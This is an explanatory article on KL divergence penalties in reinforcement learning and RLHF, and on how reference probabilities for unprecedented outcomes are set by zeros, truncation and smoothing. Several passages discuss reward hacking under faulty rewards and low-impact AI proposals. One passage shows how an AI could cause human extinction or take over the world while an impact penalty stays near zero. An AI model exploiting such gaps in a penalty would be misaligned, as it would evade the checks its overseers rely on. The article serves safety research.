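# Reference models' probabilities for unprecedented outcomes and the size of divergence penalties

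## How does a divergence penalty turn a reference probability into a cost?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent (a robot, a game-playing program, a language model) by letting it act and strengthening behaviour that earns a high numerical reward. The reward seldom captures everything the designers care about, and an agent that maximises it without restraint tends to find behaviour that scores well but is useless or harmful. As a precaution, designers often keep the agent close to behaviour that people already accept. They choose a reference model, which is a probability distribution over what a familiar agent would do or what would ordinarily happen. They then subtract from the reward a divergence penalty that grows as the agent's own distribution departs from the reference.

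The size of the penalty depends on the reference model's probabilities, some of which are based on no evidence. An unprecedented outcome is a kind of outcome that doesn't appear in the data behind the reference model, so nobody has measured how often it happens. If its reference probability is zero, the penalty rules it out, however good it would be. If its reference probability is too high, the penalty may be very small even when the outcome is drastic.

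The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With P for the agent's distribution and Q for the reference,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

which is the average, over what the agent actually does, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is zero when P and Q agree everywhere. Its unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72 in probability. The agent then maximises

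expected reward − β · D(P‖Q),

where β is a positive number that fixes the price of one nat in units of reward.

This formula is now used mostly in language models. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a KL penalty against a reference model as the most popular way, as of 2026, to restrain training on human preferences. The reference is usually the instruction-tuned model from which training started. After the model being trained writes an answer, a program adds up the log-probabilities that model gave to the answer's tokens (words or parts of words) and subtracts the same sum for the reference model to estimate the divergence. In token-level implementations, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward normally comes once, at the end of the answer, while the penalty applies to every token. Some large training runs for reasoning have dropped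 the penalty and succeeded, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

### Actions and outcomes

The x in these formulas can stand for an action or an outcome. For an assistant that drafts e-mails, an action-level penalty is large when the assistant writes sentences that the reference would seldom write, whatever happens after the e-mail is sent. An outcome-level penalty on a controller that heats a house is large when the controller brings about indoor temperatures that the house seldom reached under its old thermostat, regardless of the sequence of valve settings it used.

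In language-model training, the divergence penalty applies to actions, and the reference is a base policy, a distribution over what to write next. The clearest example of a penalty on outcomes comes from control theory. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) describes a scheme, due to Emanuel Todorov, in which the controller directly chooses a distribution over the system's next state. The penalty is the KL divergence of that distribution from the "passive dynamics", the way the system would move if left to itself.

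A policy whose actions stay close to the base policy's can still lead to very different states. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a simulated insulin controller on a faulty reward that gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. One policy gave only slightly smaller doses than the base policy, so its action distribution stayed close, yet the patient's glucose ended far outside the healthy range. They then compared an action-level KL penalty with a KL penalty on the occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits over time. On the true reward, in thousands, the base policy scored −72.6 and an unpenalised agent scored −599. The best action-level penalty gave −73.4, no improvement on the base policy, and the best occupancy penalty gave −48.9.

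Much of this happens because small divergences accumulate. The divergence between two whole sequences of actions is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. A thousand steps that each diverge by only 0.01 nats add up to 10 nats, enough in principle to make certain an event to which the reference gave a probability of 1 in 22,000. A single-turn chatbot has no gap between action and outcome, because the text is both. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the gap to return as language models hold longer conversations and use tools.

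A penalty on outcomes still does not measure harm, because a good outcome can be as far from the reference as a bad one. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) searched in small grid-based environments for a weight on an occupancy penalty that would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a cautious starting policy and one that exploited the faulty reward. In many cases no such weight existed.

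### What an improbable outcome costs

Let E be some outcome, or class of outcomes, to which the reference gives total probability q. Suppose the agent makes E certain. Inside E, the reference's probabilities sum to q, so dividing them by q turns them into a proper distribution, which is simply the reference conditioned on E. Rewriting the divergence in terms of that distribution gives

D(P‖Q) = ln(1/q) + D(P‖Q conditioned on E).

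The second term cannot be negative, so the penalty is at least ln(1/q). It equals ln(1/q) if the agent keeps the reference's relative probabilities within E. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves this for language models with right-or-wrong rewards. The algebra is the same for actions and world states. When the penalty applies to actions, q is the combined probability of every course of action that leads to E.

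The word "combined" matters for text. Suppose the reference gives each token of a particular 200-token answer a probability of one half. That exact answer has a probability of about 6 in 10⁶¹, and an agent that always produces it incurs a divergence of 139 nats. If the agent needs only some answer of the same kind, the divergence depends on the combined probability of all such answers, which may be quite high. A tiny probability for one exact string is therefore normal and doesn't show that its content is unusual under the reference.

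Making E merely likelier costs less. To raise its probability from q to μ, the cheapest distribution costs

μ ln(μ/q) + (1 − μ) ln( (1 − μ)/(1 − q) ).

Suppose the reference model gives an event a probability of one in a million. An agent that makes the event certain incurs a KL penalty of 13.8 nats, and one that gives it an even chance incurs 6.2. An agent that gives it a chance of one in a hundred, ten thousand times the reference's figure, incurs only 0.08 nats. KL divergence is an average over what the agent does, so an event the agent rarely causes adds little to the penalty, which is worrying if that event is a catastrophe.

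| Reference probability q | Cost of certainty (nats) | Cost of an even chance (nats) | Extra reward at which an even chance is optimal, β = 0.1 | The same, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 6.9 | 2.8 | 0.69 | 0.069 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 6.2 | 1.38 | 0.138 |
| One in a trillion | 27.6 | 13.1 | 2.76 | 0.276 |
| Zero | infinite | infinite | none suffices | none suffices |

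### The best response to the penalty

The last two columns follow from the distribution that maximises the penalised objective. The derivation is short, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives it in full. Treat each P(x) as an unknown, require that they sum to one, and set the derivative of the objective with respect to each of them to zero:

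R(x) − β( ln(P(x)/Q(x)) + 1 ) + λ = 0.

Here R(x) is the reward and λ is the multiplier that enforces the sum. Solving for P(x) gives

P(x) = Q(x) · exp( R(x)/β ) / Z,

with Z the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimal agent is the reference, reweighted by an exponential of the reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula to work in control theory in the 2000s and remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

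Suppose now that E earns ΔR more than everything else. The formula then says that the agent's odds on E equal the reference's odds, q/(1 − q), multiplied by exp(ΔR/β). For the agent to bring E about with probability μ, the extra reward has to be

ΔR = β · [ ln( μ/(1 − μ) ) + ln( (1 − q)/q ) ].

When q is small, each further tenfold drop in q raises the reward the agent needs by β · ln 10, or about 2.3β. If q is exactly zero, the product is zero whatever the reward.

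Raising E's probability from one in a million to one half incurs a divergence of 6.2 nats, or a penalty of 6.2β. The agent chooses that probability only when the extra reward for E reaches 13.8β. At that reward, making E certain would be no better than staying with the reference, because the penalty would cancel the extra reward. Making E happen half the time adds 6.9β in expected reward for a penalty of 6.2β, a net gain of about 0.7β.

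Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, exp(R(x)/β) acts as the evidence, and the optimal agent is the posterior. On this reading, the penalty is there to keep the reference's variety and fluency, because an agent that only maximised reward would collapse onto the single best-scoring answer. They call their account preliminary. It does not explain some regularities in how reward grows with divergence during training, and it is little help in choosing β.

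In the Bayesian reading, q is a prior, so an outcome with a tenfold smaller q needs tenfold stronger evidence. But this prior measures how often a familiar agent would do something, not whether doing it would be good. A useful invention and a disaster can both be rare, and only the reward distinguishes them. The prior may also not deserve this role. Someone who wants a decision-maker rather than a faithful model of human text may prefer to write variety into the reward and treat closeness to the reference as a temporary convenience.

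### When a cost is large

Whether 13.8 nats is a lot depends on β and the scale of the reward. At β = 0.1, a reward gain of 1 offsets 10 nats, which is not quite enough to justify making a one-in-a-million outcome certain. At β = 0.01, the same gain offsets 100 nats, well over the 13.8 needed.

Penalty coefficients in current use vary widely. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and tried coefficients from 0.005 to 1 as well as no penalty. The reward for a right answer offsets 200 nats at the smallest of these coefficients and 1 nat at the largest. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.001 in a run on school arithmetic, nominally 1,000 nats per unit of reward. These are action-level figures, and the penalty applied in training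 can differ from the one the designers specified. Shah and colleagues examined four common ways of coding the penalty and found that, even with training data freshly sampled from the current model, only one gives the correct gradient for the stated objective on its own. Another, on average, does not pull the model towards the reference at all.

For the same reason, Dymetman argues that β is hard to interpret on its own. To get valid answers 90 per cent of the time, the designers need β ≈ 0.45 if the base policy is right half the time and β ≈ 0.23 if it is right one time in ten. The same formula gives 0.062 for a base rate of one in a million and 0.034 for one in a trillion, so dividing the base rate by a further million reduces β by less than half.

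Because of the logarithm, even a large error in q changes the required reward fairly little. If a reference model puts q too low by a factor of ten, the required reward rises by 0.23 at β = 0.1 and by 0.023 at β = 0.01. Changing it by a full unit takes an error of more than four orders of magnitude at β = 0.1 and about 43 orders at β = 0.01. At small β, errors in the reward matter far more. Overrating an outcome by 0.1 at β = 0.01 has the same effect as overstating its reference probability by a factor of about 22,000.

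Small errors on individual tokens can add up to an error of many orders of magnitude, though, because they multiply across a sequence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models usually give every token a probability above zero, while the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small. A reference that underrates each of 100 successive tokens by a factor of two underrates the sequence by a factor of about 10³⁰, or 69 nats. At β = 0.1, that adds 6.9 to the reward needed, far more than a right-or-wrong reward can supply.

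### Probabilities that no frequency checks

For common outcomes, observations limit how wrong the reference's probabilities can be. If it gives an event a probability of 10 per cent, the event should occur about 100 times in 1,000 occasions, which we can check by counting. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

When an event has never happened, counting observations can put an upper limit on its probability but not a lower one above zero. If the true probability is one in a million, 10,000 independent observations have a 99 per cent chance of containing no occurrence. If it is one in a trillion, that result is all but certain, and if it is zero, the result is certain. The observations therefore barely distinguish these cases, but the penalty for making the event certain is 13.8 nats in the first, 27.6 in the second and infinite in the third. At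 the usual 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit on q is about 3 in 10,000, so the penalty under an accurate reference would be at least roughly 8 nats and could be arbitrarily large.

Even the floor depends on the observations being relevant. A reference usually gives probabilities conditional on circumstances: this prompt, this state of the power grid, this patient. If the circumstances are new, there may be no comparable observations, and a reference can then put a drastic act at one in ten without contradicting any record. The reward is also least reliable there. Laidlaw and colleagues found in all their test environments that a faulty reward tracked the true one in situations the base policy commonly visited, but stopped tracking it once training pushed the agent outside them. In new circumstances, q depends on whatever rule the reference's builders used, knowingly or not, to distribute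 probability among things they had never seen.

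## What happens when the reference gives an outcome zero probability?

The simplest rule gives zero probability to anything missing from the data. Under such a rule, a KL penalty can be finite only if the agent's distribution P is absolutely continuous with respect to the reference distribution Q, meaning that every event with zero probability under Q also has zero probability under P. If this condition fails, the sum contains a term of the form p ln(p/0) with p above zero. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) adopts the convention that such a term is infinite, which makes D(P‖Q) infinite too.

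A single outcome with zero reference probability makes the penalty infinite if the agent has any chance of causing it, however small. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing some event. If the reference gives the event a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the event adds only about 0.0000002 nats to the penalty. To add even one nat, its reference probability would need more than 400 million zeros after the decimal point. A reference probability of zero therefore has a quite different effect from any small probability that a model might plausibly produce.

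The penalty doesn't depend on whether the outcome is harmful. Suppose a house's temperature log, kept to a tenth of a degree, contains 20.9 and 21.1 but not 21.0. If the reference copies the log's frequencies, a heating controller with any chance of producing 21.0 degrees incurs an infinite penalty.

An agent can avoid an infinite action-level penalty by never taking the excluded action, but it often can't avoid an infinite outcome-level penalty, because every valve setting leaves some chance of 21.0 degrees. Every policy then scores minus infinity, so the objective no longer ranks any policy above another. If a program estimates the penalty from samples, the problem may also go unnoticed for a long time. A one-in-a-billion event has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in a million samples, and the estimate stays finite until it does.

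### The world with the AI and the world without it

An early proposal for an outcome-level penalty met this difficulty in an extreme form. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted to make it safe to give a powerful AI a simple goal such as filtering spam, which it might otherwise achieve by shutting down the internet. Their AI maximises

U = u − μR,

where u measures success at the goal, R is a penalty for impact on the world and μ is its weight. They put an upper bound on u so that no amount of success can pay for an enormous impact.

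One proposal for measuring an AI's impact is to compare the world in which the AI is on with the world in which it never came on. The start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The reference is the probability distribution over worlds given that the gas blocked the signal, which the AI calculates from its own model of the world. Because the comparison uses probabilities estimated in advance, it ignores effects that nobody could predict. For example, if the AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits and this unforeseeably swings a close election, its impact still counts as low.

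Armstrong and Levinstein point out that KL divergence fails here. The signal arrived in every world where the AI is on and in none where it is off, so no world has positive probability under both distributions. The divergence is therefore infinite in either direction, whether the AI filters spam, does nothing, or covers the Earth with factories.

They mention bounded Bregman divergences as a possible replacement but leave open whether these would work. A Bregman divergence measures how far a convex function lies above its tangent. For the sum of squares, this is the squared distance Σ(P(x) − Q(x))², which never exceeds 2.

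A bounded penalty is always finite, but it can still fail to distinguish small departures from large ones. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, another bounded measure, compares P and Q with their average and cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) studied image generators, whose outputs and training photographs both tend to lie on thin surfaces in the space of all possible images. They showed that unless the two surfaces align perfectly somewhere, both KL divergences are infinite and the Jensen–Shannon divergence equals ln 2, however close together the surfaces lie. According to *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), the gradient of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is also zero when the supports do not overlap, so it gives training no direction. In Armstrong and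 Levinstein's setting, an idle AI and one that had conquered the world would both receive a penalty of 0.69.

Their main remedy is to describe the world in less detail. They choose a very large number of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. All worlds in which these variables have the same values, after rounding, go into one cell, and the penalty compares the probabilities of cells. The start signal isn't among the variables, so a world with the AI and a world without it can share a cell. The designers must also leave out variables too closely connected with the signal, such as the AI's own electricity consumption, though the consumption of the whole county may be usable. They also seal the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is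 on.

Coarse-graining, as they call this, removes the zeros that come only from the AI's presence, but not a zero on a cell that the world without the AI could never reach. Armstrong and Levinstein face such a case when they let the AI send its operators a message, since a world without the AI would contain no message. They therefore add a second device that sends a random message if the AI is off, and compare only worlds with the same message. In one variant, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks and the second device picks one at random. Without the AI, the chance that the chosen stock does best is 1 in 1,000, which is small but above zero.

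### A complete change that scores near zero

For the penalty itself, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the largest difference in the probability of any one cell:

R = max over cells of | P(cell, given AI on) − P(cell, given AI off) |.

This formula has a weakness that they do not mention. In a world with 40 variables that behave like independent coin tosses, a further variable records whether any humans are alive. Without the AI, that variable is always "yes", so probability is spread evenly over 2⁴⁰ cells (about 1.1 trillion), with roughly 9 × 10⁻¹³ in each. If the AI kills everyone and leaves the other variables as random as before, each "alive" cell loses its 9 × 10⁻¹³ and the corresponding "dead" cell gains it. The largest difference is 9 × 10⁻¹³, so human extinction scores almost zero.

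Raising μ doesn't help. Suppose a different AI merely fixes one of the coin-like variables, say by leaving a lamp on. Half the cells double in probability and the other half drop to zero, so the largest difference is again 9 × 10⁻¹³. Any μ large enough to deter the extinction deters leaving the lamp on equally. The squared distance is hardly better, at 9 × 10⁻¹³ for the lamp and twice that for the extinction. KL divergence, with the AI's world as P, does separate them, because it is 0.69 nats for the lamp and infinite for the extinction.

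R can never exceed the largest probability that either distribution gives to a single cell. Armstrong and Levinstein want to use millions or billions of variables, and they note that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables and easily exceeds the number of particles in the reachable universe. They expect each added variable to make the penalty harder to evade, because the AI must satisfy all the constraints together. But under this formula, adding a noisy variable tends to shrink the penalty. The formula still gives a large penalty to an AI that makes the whole future predictable, as a powerful optimiser might well do, because one cell then has a probability near 1. But an AI could take over the world without making the weather any less noisy, and that noise would keep the penalty small.

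The problem comes from taking the maximum over cells. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) restate the proposal using the expected largest change in any single variable, which does not shrink as variables are added. But with a billion noisy variables, this measure is nearly always large, because at least one variable will differ greatly from its baseline by chance. Comparing each variable's probabilities separately would avoid both problems in the example, giving a largest difference of 1 for the extinction and 0.5 for the lamp, though it would miss changes that show only in combinations of variables.

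### How much detail makes something new

Whether an outcome counts as new depends on the description that the designers chose. Naiff and Goel note that any action changes the world in an enormous number of ways at the level of atoms, nearly all of them insignificant. The exact arrangement of the particles in a room is unlikely ever to recur, so a reference built by counting exact arrangements would give zero probability to everything that happens next. If the designers instead describe the room by its temperature to the nearest degree, it is almost always in a state that somebody has recorded before.

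Van Erven and Harremoës prove that merging outcomes never raises KL divergence. Suppose the reference gives 20.9 and 21.1 degrees a probability of one half each, and the heating controller produces 20.9 with probability 0.5, 21.1 with probability 0.4 and 21.0 with probability 0.1. The divergence is infinite because the reference gives 21.0 zero probability. If 21.0 and 21.1 go into one cell, both distributions give each cell a probability of one half, and the divergence is zero. Van Erven and Harremoës also show that the full-detail divergence is the least upper bound of the divergences for finite sets of cells. Refining the cells can therefore only raise the penalty towards that bound or leave it unchanged, and the bound is infinite in Armstrong and Levinstein's case.

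Merging can hide harm just as easily. If the cell were "21 degrees or above", a controller that sometimes heated the house to a lethal 60 degrees could also have a divergence of zero. The designers need cells coarse enough to ignore the position of atoms but fine enough to separate outcomes that differ in ways that matter, and physics alone doesn't determine which cells those are. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument against restricting the description to large objects such as animals, mountains and planets. An AI might calculate that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing all humans would be trivial in comparison. They conclude that the description has to reflect what people care about, which brings back some of the work that a penalty on impact was supposed to avoid.

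For the action-level penalties used on language models, the finest level of description is the token, which the model chooses from a finite vocabulary, often of around 50,000 entries. A zero probability on a token must therefore have some cause other than excessive physical detail.

### Where exact zeros come from

The oldest source of zero probabilities is counting. An n-gram model predicts the next word from how often each word followed the same few words in its training text. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word sequences, and a trillion-word text can contain at most about one in 300 billion of them. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, remark that such counts are zero almost everywhere, which is why builders of n-gram models always smooth them by moving some probability to unseen sequences.

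A neural language model gives every token a probability above zero. Its last step is a softmax, which takes a raw score (a logit) for each token, exponentiates it and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token's probability is too. Training also discourages near-zero probabilities for tokens that occur, because the loss on such a token is −ln of the probability the model gave it, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

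Programs that generate text often set some probabilities back to zero. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens and discards the rest, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches p. The discarded tokens can be ordinary ones. For a document that begins with "Donald", Hewitt and colleagues found that a version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, gave "Trump" a probability of 0.96. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 then removes every other continuation, including "Duck". If only the agent uses truncated sampling, D(P‖Q) stays finite, because the reference still gives a nonzero probability to every token the agent might choose. If the reference is the truncated model, an agent that might write "Donald Duck" incurs an infinite action-level penalty.

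The same failure can arise between two copies of one model. In large training runs, one program often generates the answers and another updates the model. *Stale but Stable* (2026) explains that if the generator uses top-p sampling and the trainer evaluates the untruncated model, the trainer gives positive probability to tokens that the generator could never have produced. The trained policy may then not be absolutely continuous with respect to the policy that supplied its data. One fix is to copy the generator's mask into the trainer by setting the logits of the excluded tokens to minus infinity, so that both assign zero probability to the same tokens. The paper's experiments avoided these zeros by turning truncation off, and the KL divergence between trainer and generator stayed around 0.001.

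Rounding can also produce a zero. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵. The probability of the 200-token answer discussed earlier is far smaller than that, so a program that multiplied its token probabilities would get exactly zero and an infinite penalty. Adding their logarithms avoids this problem, which is one reason training programs work with log-probabilities.

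Image generators of the kind Arjovsky and Bottou studied have zeros built into their structure. They turn a short list of random numbers into an image with far more dimensions, so their possible outputs form a vanishingly thin slice of all images. Researchers often assume that real photographs lie on such a slice too, but *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) argues that natural data only lie close to a thin surface and that no output is strictly impossible. On that view, the exact zeros result from the generator's design. A missing five-word sequence, a discarded token and a rounding error also produce zeros without any evidence that the outcome cannot happen.

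### Reversing the divergence

Swapping the two distributions removes most of the infinities. D(Q‖P) averages over what the reference does, so an outcome that the reference never produces contributes nothing directly. Suppose that the agent copies the reference except that it moves a share ε of its probability to outcomes that Q excludes. Everything else shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε, and

D(Q‖P) = −ln(1 − ε).

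| Probability moved to outcomes that Q excludes | D(P‖Q), nats | D(Q‖P), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | infinite | 0.01 |
| 50 per cent | infinite | 0.69 |
| 99 per cent | infinite | 4.6 |
| 100 per cent | infinite | infinite |

At β = 0.1, a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that the reference excludes would reduce the agent's reward by 0.001. Arjovsky and Bottou describe the same asymmetry in image generation. When the real images come first in the formula, the penalty is very small for producing fake-looking pictures and very large for failing to cover some of the real ones.

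The reversed penalty is also infinite if an agent completely avoids a mistake that the reference sometimes makes, even a dangerous one that the reference makes only once in a million times. Under D(P‖Q), the penalty for dropping that mistake is about a millionth of a nat. Armstrong and Levinstein wrote their KL divergence with the AI-free world first, which is the reversed direction. The order makes no difference at full physical detail, because both versions are infinite, but it would matter a good deal after coarse-graining.

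### The case for exact zeros

An infinite penalty is useful if the reference is right to exclude the outcome. Whenever D(P‖Q) is finite, P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, so an agent with a finite penalty never produces anything that Q rules out. This holds even if a faulty reward for the outcome is far too high. If the reference probability is tiny but positive, a large enough reward outweighs the penalty.

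An outcome outside the reference's support can also make its later predictions unreliable. Hewitt and colleagues took an n-gram model that predicts each word from the previous four and mixed in a little uniform probability over the whole vocabulary. The original model wrote locally coherent text, but the smoothed model did so only until it picked a word that had never followed the preceding four in training. That left it with a history it hadn't seen in training, so its next word came from the uniform part alone, and the text became a jumble of unrelated words. This suggests that the probabilities a penalty's reference gives after an unprecedented step may mean very little, and that forbidding the step can be safer than relying on them.

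Truncation works well in text generation for a similar reason. Hewitt and colleagues treat a neural model as a mixture of the true distribution and a roughly uniform one, and they use truncation to remove the uniform part. In their tests, people found long documents more plausible when the cut-off depended on how uncertain the model was. But they acknowledge that no cut-off is guaranteed to keep every word the true distribution allows. They therefore weigh losing good words against admitting bad ones, and their method suits cases in which admitting bad ones is much worse. That is true of disasters, but for most novel outcomes it is less clear which error is worse.

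The argument is therefore strongest when the zero reflects knowledge, as when engineers mask a command they know is destructive, and weak when it reflects a gap in the data. It is also weaker when the zero applies to an action, because blocking an action doesn't rule out the outcome. For example, a controller that may not open a valve fully can still flood the building through many small, permitted openings.

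## How much probability does smoothing give to something never seen?

When a zero in a reference model reflects only a gap in the data, the usual repair is smoothing, which moves some probability to unseen outcomes. Someone has to decide how much to move and how to divide it among them. *The Zero Frequency Problem* (1989), a review of text compression methods, is named for the task of estimating how likely a novel event is. A compressor gives likely symbols short codes and unlikely ones long codes, and it nearly always has to reserve some codes for unexpected symbols, such as new words. The ideal length of a code is the negative logarithm of a probability, so the ideal code length for a new word is the same quantity as the divergence penalty for a new outcome.

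*An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* (Chen and Goodman, 1998) gives an example with three training sentences: "John read Moby Dick", "Mary read a different book" and "She read a book by Cher". An n-gram model based on pairs of words gives "Cher read a book" zero probability, because "read" never follows "Cher" in the training text. A speech recogniser built on these counts would never transcribe the sentence, no matter how clear the recording was.

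### Adding a constant to every count

The simplest rule pretends that every possible outcome occurred once more than it did. If there are N observations and s possible outcomes (cells), an outcome seen r times gets probability

(r + 1) / (N + s).

Laplace's rule of succession, or "add-one" smoothing, adds one to the count in every cell, where a cell can be an action or a state of the world. In one example, it raises the probability of the sentence "Cher read a book" from zero to about 0.00003.

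Good (1953) explains in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* that the rule assumes every way of distributing probability over the s cells is equally likely before any data are seen. When s is huge, almost all of those distributions spread probability thinly over an enormous number of cells. Using the rule therefore means starting with a strong belief that most observations will be new.

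Suppose a record contains 1,000 observations. One outcome occurred 500 times, nine occurred 50 times each, and 50 occurred once each, so the record covers 60 cells. The table gives the KL penalty, ln(1/q), for making various events certain when the reference model uses add-one smoothing.

| What the agent makes certain | 10,000 possible cells | 2¹⁰⁰ possible cells |
|---|---|---|
| One particular unseen cell | 9.3 nats | 69.3 nats |
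| The cell seen 500 times | 3.1 nats | 63.1 nats |
| Some unseen cell or other | 0.1 nats | practically 0 |
| Some cell in the record | 2.3 nats | 62.3 nats |

In both columns, the divergence penalty for a particular unseen cell is only ln(501), or 6.2 nats, larger than for the cell that made up half the record. The number of cells appears in both probabilities and cancels in their ratio. At β = 0.1, an extra reward of 0.62 is enough to make the optimal agent as likely to produce the unseen outcome as the most common one.

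A hundred yes-or-no variables produce 2¹⁰⁰ cells, and Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to describe the world with millions of variables. Even with 2¹⁰⁰ cells, smoothing puts nearly all the probability on outcomes that never happened. The penalty is then at least 62 nats for staying within recorded outcomes and almost zero for doing something new, which is the opposite of what the designers wanted.

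Add-one is nonetheless a good rule by one standard criterion, the KL divergence from the true distribution to the estimated one, taken in the worst case over all possible truths. Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025) note in *Besting Good–Turing* that any rule that adds a constant achieves the best possible order of worst-case error. But when the number of cells, s, far exceeds the number of observations, N, even the best estimator's worst-case error grows like ln(s/N), according to Orlitsky and Suresh (2015) in *Competitive Distribution Estimation*. For 1,000 observations and 2¹⁰⁰ cells, that is about 62 nats.

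Adding a smaller constant k to each count gives unseen cells less probability. The estimate becomes (r + k)/(N + ks), and with k = ½, a common choice, the log probability of an unseen cell is 6.9 nats lower than that of the cell seen 500 times. With k = 1/s, the additions total one extra observation shared among all the cells. The chance of something new is then about 1 in 1,000 whether there are ten thousand cells or 2¹⁰⁰, but the log probability of a particular unseen cell is −16.1 nats with ten thousand cells and −76.2 nats with 2¹⁰⁰.

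Gale and Sampson (1995), in *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*, tested both constants on 20 artificial texts of 100,000 words, for which they knew the true probabilities. For words that occurred between zero and ten times, the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about 3 with k = ½ and about 400, or 6 nats, with k = 1/s. The additive rules did worst on unseen words, even though Gale and Sampson supplied the number of unseen words.

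### The total probability of something new

Good objected that additive rules ignore most of the evidence. Fifty outcomes seen exactly once suggest that there are many rare outcomes. If the 1,000 observations had instead been spread evenly over ten outcomes, a new outcome would seem much less likely, but add-one smoothing would give each unseen outcome the same probability as before.

His alternative came from Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on codebreaking during the Second World War. Take one observation out of the record and check whether the rest contains another of the same kind. If it doesn't, that observation would have counted as new. Repeating this for every observation picks out exactly those outcomes that occur once. If n₁ is the number of such outcomes, the estimated chance that the next observation will be new is

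n₁ / N.

In the example this is 50/1,000, or 5 per cent, so making "something new" certain gives a divergence of ln(20), or 3.0 nats. The estimate can be made without knowing the number of possible cells. Gale and Sampson applied it to 30,902 strings of speech sounds, of which 120 occurred once, and estimated that about 39 of the next 10,000 strings would be new.

The probability given to new outcomes has to come from the ones already seen. The Good–Turing method therefore treats an outcome seen r times as if it had occurred

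r* = (r + 1) · nᵣ₊₁ / nᵣ

times, where nᵣ is the number of outcomes seen exactly r times. In the example no outcome occurred exactly twice, so n₂ is zero and the formula would give the 50 outcomes seen once no probability at all. Users have to smooth the series n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on first. Gale and Sampson fitted a straight line to it on logarithmic scales, and their typical error in the test on artificial texts was only about 15 per cent.

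The 5 per cent estimate varies little by chance. Good showed that the variance of n₁, the number of outcomes seen exactly once, is no larger than its expected value. So n₁ should vary by about 7 around 50, which changes the penalty for a new outcome by about 0.14 nats. The estimate is much less reliable when new outcomes are very rare. If n₁ is zero, the estimate is also zero and the penalty is infinite again.

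Many guarantees for the method limit the absolute error. With 1,000 observations, the one used in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) puts the true unseen probability within about 6 percentage points of its expected value 95 per cent of the time. A penalty, however, depends on ratios. An overestimate of 0.1 percentage points matters little if the true probability is 5 per cent, but if it is one in a million, the estimate is too high by a factor of about 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

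*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no estimator of the missing mass, the total probability of everything unseen, has a relative error that shrinks to zero for every distribution. The proof starts from a distribution in which each outcome is half as likely as the one before. It then splits the probability at each step between two neighbouring outcomes, giving one quarter to one and three quarters to the other, in either order. Two such distributions can produce the same sample but have missing masses in the ratio 7 to 5, and no estimator can tell from the sample which is right. The log of that ratio is only 0.34 nats, so the theorem rules out an estimator that always converges but does not show that the error must be large. The paper also shows that the Good–Turing estimate converges under a stronger assumption, that the number of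 outcomes seen once keeps growing with the sample, as it does for heavy-tailed data such as word frequencies.

The estimate also depends on how people group outcomes into kinds. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies n₁/N to language models' outputs, grouping them by wording. Paraphrases then count as separate kinds, which raises n₁, so the paper treats its results as upper bounds on novelty. *Forking* (2026) uses a version of the method to predict how often a familiar context will have a new continuation. The predictions tracked the decline in novelty as contexts became more frequent, but they were too low. Both papers test the method on text, so their results are about actions.

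### Dividing the unseen share

An agent pays only 3.0 nats for "something new" if it spreads its choices over the unseen outcomes in the same proportions as the reference. Producing one particular outcome costs more. If m is the total unseen probability and π(x) is the fraction of it that the reference gives to outcome x, the cost of making x certain is

ln(1/m) + ln(1/π(x)).

The Good–Turing method estimates m, the total probability of all unseen outcomes, but not π, the probability of a particular one. If m is 0.05 and a million unseen outcomes are equally likely, each has a probability of 5 in 100 million and a penalty of 16.8 nats. With ten thousand unseen outcomes, the penalty would be 12.2 nats.

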